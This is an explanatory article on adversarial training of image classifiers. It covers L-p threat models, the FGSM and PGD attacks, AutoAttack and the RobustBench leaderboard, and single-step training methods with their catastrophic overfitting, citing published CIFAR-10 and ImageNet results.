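# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and what early stopping, weight averaging and extra data add to it

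## What is an L-p adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial training is a method of making machine-learning classifiers, mostly image classifiers, harder to mislead. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each image to make the model's prediction as wrong as possible, and the model learns from the altered image with its correct label. The algorithm is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, while simpler methods take one.

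*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) drew wide attention to neural networks' vulnerability to small changes in their input. The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes around a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

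### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Training it requires a loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and it rises to about 4.6 when the probability falls to 0.01.

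The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change. In ordinary training those quantities are the network's weights, and the training algorithm adjusts them slightly to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases slightly. Backpropagation computes both kinds of gradient, so computing the attacker's gradient takes about as much computation as a step of training.

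### The L-p ball

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. Without limits, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its label. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the L-p threat model, the attacker's goal is usually to cause any wrong label, and the attacker may make any change to the image whose size, measured in a chosen L-p norm, stays within a radius epsilon.

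The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single value moves. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared movements. All the inputs within epsilon of the original form a ball around it. For an image of two pixels, the L-infinity ball would be a square and the L2 ball a disc. An adversarial example is any point in the ball, with its pixel values still in the legal range, that the model misclassifies.

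Researchers have done most of this work on CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, frog, truck and so on), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel. That makes 3,072 values, each stored as an integer from 0 to 255 and usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The standard L-infinity radius is 8/255, so each value may change by up to eight integer steps, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has a standard radius of 4/255. Each value can change by only half as much, but an image at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values.

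The usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to change one value by half its range, or to change all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each. Changing every value by eight steps, which the L-infinity ball allows, gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well outside the L2 ball.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the field chose these radii so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. If the model's label changes while the true label does not, the model has made an error. Carlini and colleagues call the L-p threat model "highly limited" as a description of real attackers, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

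### A linear example, and the fast gradient sign method

Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, x = (0.5, 0.2), and outputs "positive" when the score w · x is above zero. With w = (3, −1), the score is 3 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the label is positive. Suppose this label is correct.

An attacker can now move each input by at most epsilon. Lowering the first input by epsilon reduces the score by 3 × epsilon, and raising the second by epsilon reduces it by another epsilon, because its weight is negative. The largest possible drop is therefore 4 × epsilon. The factor 4 is the L1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, |3| + |−1|. With epsilon = 0.1, the input becomes (0.4, 0.3) and the score is 0.9, still positive. With epsilon = 0.4, the input becomes (0.1, 0.6) and the score is −0.3, so the label flips. The attacker can flip the label whenever epsilon exceeds 1.3 / 4 = 0.325.

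An L2 attacker with the same epsilon does a little less harm. Its best move is directly against w, which lowers the score by epsilon times the Euclidean length of w, which is √10, or about 3.16. At epsilon = 0.4 the score is still above zero, at 0.035. Whether a model is robust at a given point can therefore depend on the norm as well as the radius.

With two inputs, 0.4 is a big change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that with thousands of inputs, many small changes can add up to a large one. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the worst L-infinity change moves the score by epsilon × m × n, even though no single input moves by more than epsilon. Random noise of the same size has much less effect, largely because it mostly cancels itself out. For 3,072 weights of equal size, adding or subtracting epsilon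 at random typically moves the score by only epsilon × m × √n, about 55 times less than the worst change.

The attack on the linear model needed only the sign of each weight. A deep network has no single weight per input, but near a given image one can approximate its loss by a straight-line function whose slopes are the input gradient. The attacker wants the loss to go up, so the best move under the approximation is to push every value by the full epsilon in the direction of its slope:

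x′ = x + epsilon × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In the worked example, the slopes of the loss have signs (−, +), and the formula gives the same change found by hand. For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, the formula is always exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%, and FGSM at epsilon = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

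FGSM is an approximation on deep networks, and how good an approximation is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks have adversarial examples because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this in its experiments, where the original image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different linear pieces of the network, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. FGSM works well enough as an attack either way, but a single straight step can miss a lot when the loss surface bends, which is why many small steps are used instead.

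### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which the model gives the right label at every point in the ball around the image. High clean accuracy does not guarantee any robust accuracy. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, lists an ordinarily trained network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at radius 8/255.

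In practice, researchers measure robustness as the share of images a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack, and the result depends heavily on the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD training standard, reports such figures for one CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

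Those were white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker, who doesn't have the weights, can query the target repeatedly and watch how its scores change, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and use them against the target. Examples built on a substitute often work, and Szegedy and colleagues had already seen adversarial examples cause errors in networks trained on separate data. When Mądry and colleagues built PGD examples on an independently trained copy of their network, the original classified 64.2% of them correctly. When the copy had been trained only on natural images, the original classified 86.0% correctly, only slightly below its accuracy on clean images.

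Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model and its defence, on the security principle that a defence should not rely on its design staying secret. A defence that withstands this attacker also protects against attackers who know less, but not the other way round.

### Why the measured figure is only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, because it finds a misclassified point inside the ball. A failed attack can mean either that no such point exists or that the search missed it. In the second case the image is wrongly counted as robust, so measured robust accuracy is either equal to the true value or too high.

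Checking every image in the ball is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and, at a radius of 8/255, most of them can take 17 settings. No efficient exact method is known either, since computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Certification methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but this bound is often far below the true value.

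A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is. In the documentation for the *RobustBench* software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small example with 50 images and one robust model. Under a basic PGD attack, the model classifies 58.0% of the images correctly. Running two stronger variants one after the other lowers this to 52.0%, a difference of three images.

### AutoAttack

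For years, researchers tested their own defences using attack settings they had chosen themselves, and many of their robustness claims failed when others tested the defences. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in response, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced many of PGD's failures to the step size, which the tester has to choose and can choose badly, and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a thousand leaves every predicted label unchanged, but the probability of the top class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the model looks robust.

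The first of AutoAttack's four components, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with a step size of twice epsilon and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

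The second component runs the same algorithm on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Let a be the score of the correct class, b the highest score among the wrong classes, and s1 and s3 the largest and third-largest scores overall. The loss is −(a − b) / (s1 − s3). It is positive only when the model misclassifies the input, and multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change it. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

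The third attack, FAB, instead looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class, again with nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack, without using gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

Croce and Hein fixed every AutoAttack setting in advance for all datasets and norms, so the tester has nothing to tune. The first three attacks use 100 iterations per run, and the last uses 5,000 queries. The variety of attacks compensates for not tailoring them to each model. One published model with a clean accuracy of 81.30% kept 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone, but only 40.22% under the full ensemble. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for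 all but one, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten points. The network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, three points below its reported figure, which is a relatively small drop.

The robust accuracy AutoAttack reports is still an upper bound on the true value. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Much of that drop came from Square Attack, which is suspicious because an attack without gradients should not beat attacks that use them. Rerunning Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the gradient attacks' result.

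### RobustBench, its datasets and its model names

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and its maintainers rerun the test themselves. They admit only models that a standard attack can fairly test. Each entry gives the clean accuracy, the AutoAttack accuracy, any lower accuracy found with another attack, the architecture, the place of publication, and whether the model was trained on data beyond the standard set. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models in four tracks.

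| Dataset | Norm and radius | Most that one value can move | Robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 steps of 255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | half the range, if nothing else moves | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 steps of 255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 4 steps of 255 | 30 |

CIFAR-100 has the same format and number of images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. Papers quote the first row most often. Its test set has 10,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points on that leaderboard.

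Most of the CIFAR entries are WideResNets, a design introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. WideResNets widen these blocks by using more feature channels per layer. The numbers in a model's name give its depth and width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design, with 36.5 million parameters. The parameter count grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the square of width, so going from WRN-40-4 to WRN-40-8 raises it from 8.9 million to 35.7 million. By the same arithmetic, WRN-70-16, which often appears near the top of the leaderboard, is about seven times the size of WRN-28-10.

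## How does PGD adversarial training work?

Adversarial training aims to make a network's loss small on the worst version of each training image that the threat model allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem, with a maximum nested inside a minimum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that move no pixel value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner problem), and the trainer chooses θ to minimize that maximum (the outer problem). Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

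The objective does not depend on any particular attack. A cross-entropy below about 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so if the true inner maximum for an image is below that figure, no perturbation in S can make the model misclassify it. The objective also covers older methods. Training on FGSM examples, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried, approximates the inner maximum with a single step.

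PGD training approximates both halves of the problem because neither can be solved exactly in practice. The loss has many separate peaks inside the ball around an image, and finding good weights for a deep network is hard even without an attacker.

### The training loop

One update of the weights goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, draw a random starting change, with every value between −epsilon and +epsilon.
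3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the changed image, and move every value by a small fixed step in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Project back into the ball. In L-infinity this only means clipping each value of the total change to the range from −epsilon to +epsilon. Then clip the image itself to legal pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times, keeping the weights fixed.
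6. Compute the loss on the final images, using the original correct labels, and update the weights once to lower it.

The algorithm then discards the perturbed images. When the same original image comes up in the next epoch (one pass through the training set), the algorithm searches again from scratch, using the network's current weights. For the L2 norm, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than epsilon to that length.

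Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, epsilon is 8, the step size is 2 and the attack takes ten steps. Suppose also that the random start adds 5 and that the loss rises whenever this value falls. The first six steps take the change from +5 to +3, +1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. The seventh would take it to −9, which is outside the ball, so the projection puts it back at −8. The last three steps each push it to −10, and the projection returns it to −8. The value ends at 112.

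In a real run, the sign of a slope can flip partway through, because the slope at one value depends on the other 3,071, which are also changing. PGD therefore recomputes the slopes after every small step.

The number and size of the steps have to suit the width of the ball, which is 16 units in this example. Ten steps of 2 units cover 20, enough to cross the ball from any starting point. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of 2, which cover only 14, so a value that starts above +6 cannot reach −8. In some later tests, they used 100 steps with a total travel of 2.5 times epsilon to make sure the attack could always reach the edge.

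### Why a short search seems to be enough

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which is not guaranteed to be the highest in the ball of allowed perturbations. If it were often much lower than the highest, the network would train on weak examples and remain vulnerable to a stronger attack.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image and ran each search until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, although the losses were much lower for the PGD-trained ones. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between the changes to the image were close to 90 degrees. So the ball contains many distinct peaks of similar height, and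 one run does nearly as well as the best of 100,000. The loss also levelled off after a few steps, so training can use a short search from one random start per image, particularly as the image will get a new start in the next epoch.

From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients of the loss. They accepted that the loss could have a much higher, isolated peak somewhere, and compared their position to cryptography, where security is also guaranteed only against attackers with limited computation. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 network, which lost little of its measured robustness when tested with AutoAttack, released three years later.

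The conjecture was a less reliable guide to their MNIST network, which was trained against L-infinity changes. When they attacked it with L2 changes, PGD could hardly find an adversarial example even at a radius of 4.5, where the changes are big enough to alter the digit for a human reader. An attack that uses no gradients showed that the network was much more brittle than the PGD results suggested. The probable cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to the attacker although adversarial examples remain. This doesn't strictly contradict the conjecture, because the successful attack did not use gradients. But tightly clustered PGD losses evidently don't prove that no higher loss exists.

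Another problem is that PGD maximises cross-entropy, whereas the attacker wants to cause a misclassification. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher and his co-workers point out that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so minimising it is a sound way to reduce errors, but an attack that maximises it need not cause one. Suppose there are three classes and two candidate changes to an input. With the first change, the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and the others have 0.30 each, so the label is still right and the loss is 0.92. With the second, the correct class has 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.54, so the label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first change, even though only the second causes an error. Cevher and his co-workers propose an inner problem that tries each wrong class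 in turn and raises its score above that of the correct class. The attacker and the trainer then have different objectives, which is why the title says "non-zero sum".

### Why the gradient at the worst point can train the weights

Step 6 of the loop treats the perturbed image as fixed, even though the worst image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result in optimisation, gives conditions under which the trainer can ignore this dependence.

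Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over all δ in S. The theorem assumes that S is compact (closed and bounded, as an L-p ball is), that g is continuous and has a gradient in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and the slope is the largest value of

h · ∇g(θ, δ*)

over all the changes δ* that attain the maximum, where ∇g is the gradient with respect to the weights. If exactly one change attains it, the result is simpler: the gradient of φ is just ∇g(θ, δ*), the ordinary training gradient at the worst image. To first order, the shift of the worst image adds nothing.

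Real networks violate these assumptions, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and copy any positive one, and some use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Both put kinks in the loss, where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should almost never land on one. PGD also finds local peaks, while the theorem is about the global maximum. They argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the local peak is the highest point. The update then makes progress against the example PGD found, which is a weaker result than progress against everything in the ball.

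Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that the maximiser need not be unique: if several changes tie for the worst, the gradient at any one of them still gives an update that lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) showed that this is false. Their coauthor Cevher gives a counterexample in which the network has a single weight θ, δ ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss is θ × δ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so the update moves θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss from its minimum.

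The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and inferred that it falls when they move the other way. This inference is valid for a smooth function but can fail for one with a kink, such as |θ|, which rises in both directions from its minimum at θ = 0.

Near-ties do occur in practice. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starts end at clearly separate changes with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found. This makes the search less dependent on its starting point, but it is a problem for applying Danskin's theorem. Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative update based on the correct reading of the theorem. It improved robustness faster early in training, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale values using statistics of the batch). Plain PGD training still did better in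 the usual networks, with ReLU and batch normalisation, and they say that current theory cannot explain why.

So the case for the update is mostly empirical. In the original experiments, the loss on freshly computed PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

### The original results

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network and a version ten times as wide. They trained each network in three ways: on ordinary images, on FGSM examples and on seven-step PGD examples. The attacks used a radius of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on the full test set.

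| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Networks trained with FGSM classified FGSM images very accurately but had no robustness to PGD. They even classified FGSM images better than clean ones, although a real attack should lower accuracy. This effect is called label leaking. It happens because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise them instead of resisting them. The problem is milder at smaller radii, where the loss is often close to linear and FGSM finds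 much the same examples as PGD.

Of the three training methods, only PGD training gave robustness against PGD, and it lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points in the wide network and 13.3 in the simple one. With PGD training, the wide network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for the simple one, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only slightly higher, at 45.8% compared with 43.7%. Its loss on the PGD examples used in training was 0.0218, compared with 1.11 for the simple network. A loss of 0.0218 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class. The wide network therefore classified almost all of the attacked training images correctly, but it misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. This failure to generalise also appears in robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training.

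Very small networks fail in a different way. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks could learn to classify digits from ordinary images, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. The paper's explanation is that a straight line can separate two sets of points yet cut through the squares around them, so a boundary that avoids all the squares has to be more complicated.

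A larger MNIST network had the best results in the paper. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Training used a radius of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. The network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 93.2% under a 40-step PGD attack, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. With ordinary training, the same network's accuracy under FGSM was 6.4%.

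The MNIST network resisted attacks by thresholding pixels, which suits digit images because their pixels are mostly near-black or near-white. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Combined with the ReLU, such a filter outputs nothing until a pixel passes a certain brightness. At a radius of 0.3, an attack can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and lower a white one to 0.7 at most, so a threshold between the two removes the attack's changes. Robustness fell sharply once the radius went slightly above 0.3. Thresholding doesn't work this way on colour photographs, which have many intermediate values, and on CIFAR-10 robustness declined gradually as the radius grew. When the researchers built the thresholds in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD defeated the resulting networks on every test image.

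### What an update costs

An ordinary update takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass on the same batch, so an update with K steps takes K + 1 times as much computation, which is 8 times for the seven-step recipe and 11 times for ten steps. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, one epoch goes from 50,000 gradient computations to 400,000 or 550,000. The original seven-step run took about 83 hours.

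Most of this work goes into the attack, so researchers have looked for cheaper ones.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to use gradients that PGD training wastes. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the images, but PGD training uses only the image gradient at every step except the last. "Free" training uses both gradients to update the images and the weights at the same time, and repeats this m times on each batch before moving to the next. The perturbation carries over from one batch to the next, even though it was computed for different images. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation level with ordinary training.

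More replays strengthen the attack but lower clean accuracy, because the network sees the same images many times in a row. With m = 2 replays, a wide residual network reached 91.45% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 33.41% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. With m = 8 it reached 85.96% and 46.33%, and both figures were lower with m = 10. The m = 8 run was about as robust as the original PGD run and took 785 minutes, around a sixth of the time. On CIFAR-100, m = 8 was also the best setting, with 62.13% clean accuracy and 25.88% under 20-step PGD.

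### Can one step be enough?

"Free" training produces robust networks with FGSM-sized steps, although earlier FGSM training had not. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) suspected that the starting point explained the difference, because "free" training starts each step from a leftover perturbation, while FGSM starts from the clean image. They therefore kept FGSM's single step but started it from a random point inside the ball. Each update then needs two backward passes, one for the image and one for the weights.

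They also sped up training with half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, both general techniques borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, all of which use both techniques. They tested the models against 50-step PGD with ten restarts at 8/255.

| Attack in training | Clean | Under PGD | Minutes |
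|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training comes out 4.6 points ahead of FGSM training with a random start when both use the same speed-ups. Their conclusion that the two are equally effective holds if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD. The table also shows that training time fell from 80 hours to a few minutes mostly because of faster schedules, faster arithmetic and other differences in set-up, which cut PGD training itself to 69 minutes. Replacing PGD's seven steps with one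 cut the time by a further factor of about six.

The two rows with 0.00% are the more important finding. Both networks had good clean accuracy, and their training loss looked normal. When Wong and colleagues used early stopping on the run that started from clean images, the network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, so it had been robust before losing all of its robustness later in training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

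Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of FGSM adversarial training in which accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to about zero within a few epochs, and sometimes within one, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. It differs from robust overfitting, which is gradual and also affects PGD training.

A random start doesn't solve this problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, doubled the radius to 16/255 and found that FGSM training with a random start reached only 22.24% accuracy under PGD, against 30.65% for training with ten-step PGD. They argue that random starts help because they make the perturbation shorter, not because they make the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves every value by the full epsilon. A value that starts at a random point and then moves by epsilon often stops short of the edge of the allowed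 range, so the typical length of the whole change is at most about 82% of the FGSM length. The shorter perturbation helps because FGSM's straight-line approximation to the loss is more accurate over shorter distances.

This fits the results of Wong and colleagues. By the same formula, a step of 10/255 gives a change of at most about 89% of the full length, and their network did not collapse. It did collapse with a step of 16/255. That step is twice the radius, so it moves every value to the edge wherever it started, and the change is back to full length.

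*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18, a residual network of 18 layers, with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. Pan then repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the FGSM and PGD changes, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM no longer pointed towards the adversarial examples, so the network was in effect training on harmless images. The collapse did not show up under three-step PGD, a weaker attack, where accuracy appeared to rise to 86%.

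Training doesn't reverse the collapse in robustness because the training loss hardly changes as the weights drift, so its gradient does almost nothing to push them back. Pan measured this along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust during the collapse, to the collapsed weights. Along that line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69 to 77% of its value.

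Other explanations focus on what the network learns. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, traces the onset of catastrophic overfitting to abnormal adversarial examples, images that FGSM has altered without making them harder to classify. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them, and the network comes to depend on what Lin calls pseudo-robust shortcuts. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the FGSM pattern to the trigger of a backdoor, a planted signal that switches a network to a different behaviour. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's, since they describe the shortcut and Pan's measurements show why the training loss doesn't steer the network away from it. Label leaking, which Mądry and colleagues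 saw in 2017, looks like the same phenomenon, observed when it was less well understood.

*SORA* (2026) groups many of the proposed remedies by strategy, including added noise, extra penalties in the loss and step sizes that adapt during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when the input gradients at two nearby points differ. This addresses the cause they had identified, but the additional gradient computations take up much of the time saved.

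### How close single-step training now comes

These methods used to be hard to compare because each paper used its own network and schedule. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them and trained each with three random seeds, for 100 epochs, without extra data. The CIFAR networks were all ResNet-18s. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with the standard deviation across seeds.

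| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 44 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 |
| "Free" | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 |
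| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and perturbed images, LIET removes information about the label from the attack, and FGSM-PGI starts its single step from perturbations saved earlier in training. All three beat plain PGD by more than five points, but the comparison is misleading because the single-step methods in the benchmark use weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average, and plain PGD doesn't. The best single-step method is 0.4 points behind PGD with weight averaging and takes well under half the time.

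The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images, which is why the bottom row doesn't show 0%. For plain FGSM, that checkpoint comes from before the collapse, and the result is close to what Wong and colleagues got by stopping early. The spread of 5.33 points for FGSM with a random start suggests the same instability from seed to seed.

The ranking also depends on which attack is used for testing. LIET, a single-step method, scores 56.69% under ten-step PGD, compared with 55.05% for PGD training with averaging, but it scores lower than PGD training with averaging under AutoAttack. A single-step method that beats PGD training in a PGD test may therefore not be more robust overall.

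By November 2026 the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 had almost closed. Pan, a co-author of LIET, combined penalties similar to those of NuAT and FGSM-PGI with a safeguard that returns training to the running average of the weights whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. This method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four seeds. Training took 63 minutes, compared with about two hours for PGD. On the harder datasets, the method beat PGD with averaging, by 27.15% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100 and by 20.47% to 19.77% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

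These methods are still more delicate than PGD training. NuAT, the best of the published ones on CIFAR-10, reaches only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, and Pan's method falls to 11.2% there with the penalty strength that works best on CIFAR-10. Without the safeguard, half of the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's method collapsed. In one run with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the average deteriorated before the reset, and the network finished at 7.94%. Four seeds without a collapse are weak evidence of safety, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that stability can depend on one part of the method. It replaces the sign step with one that moves values less where the gradient is small, and reaches 49.62% on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the computation of plain FGSM training. With an ordinary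 FGSM step in the same recipe, one of three seeds collapsed.

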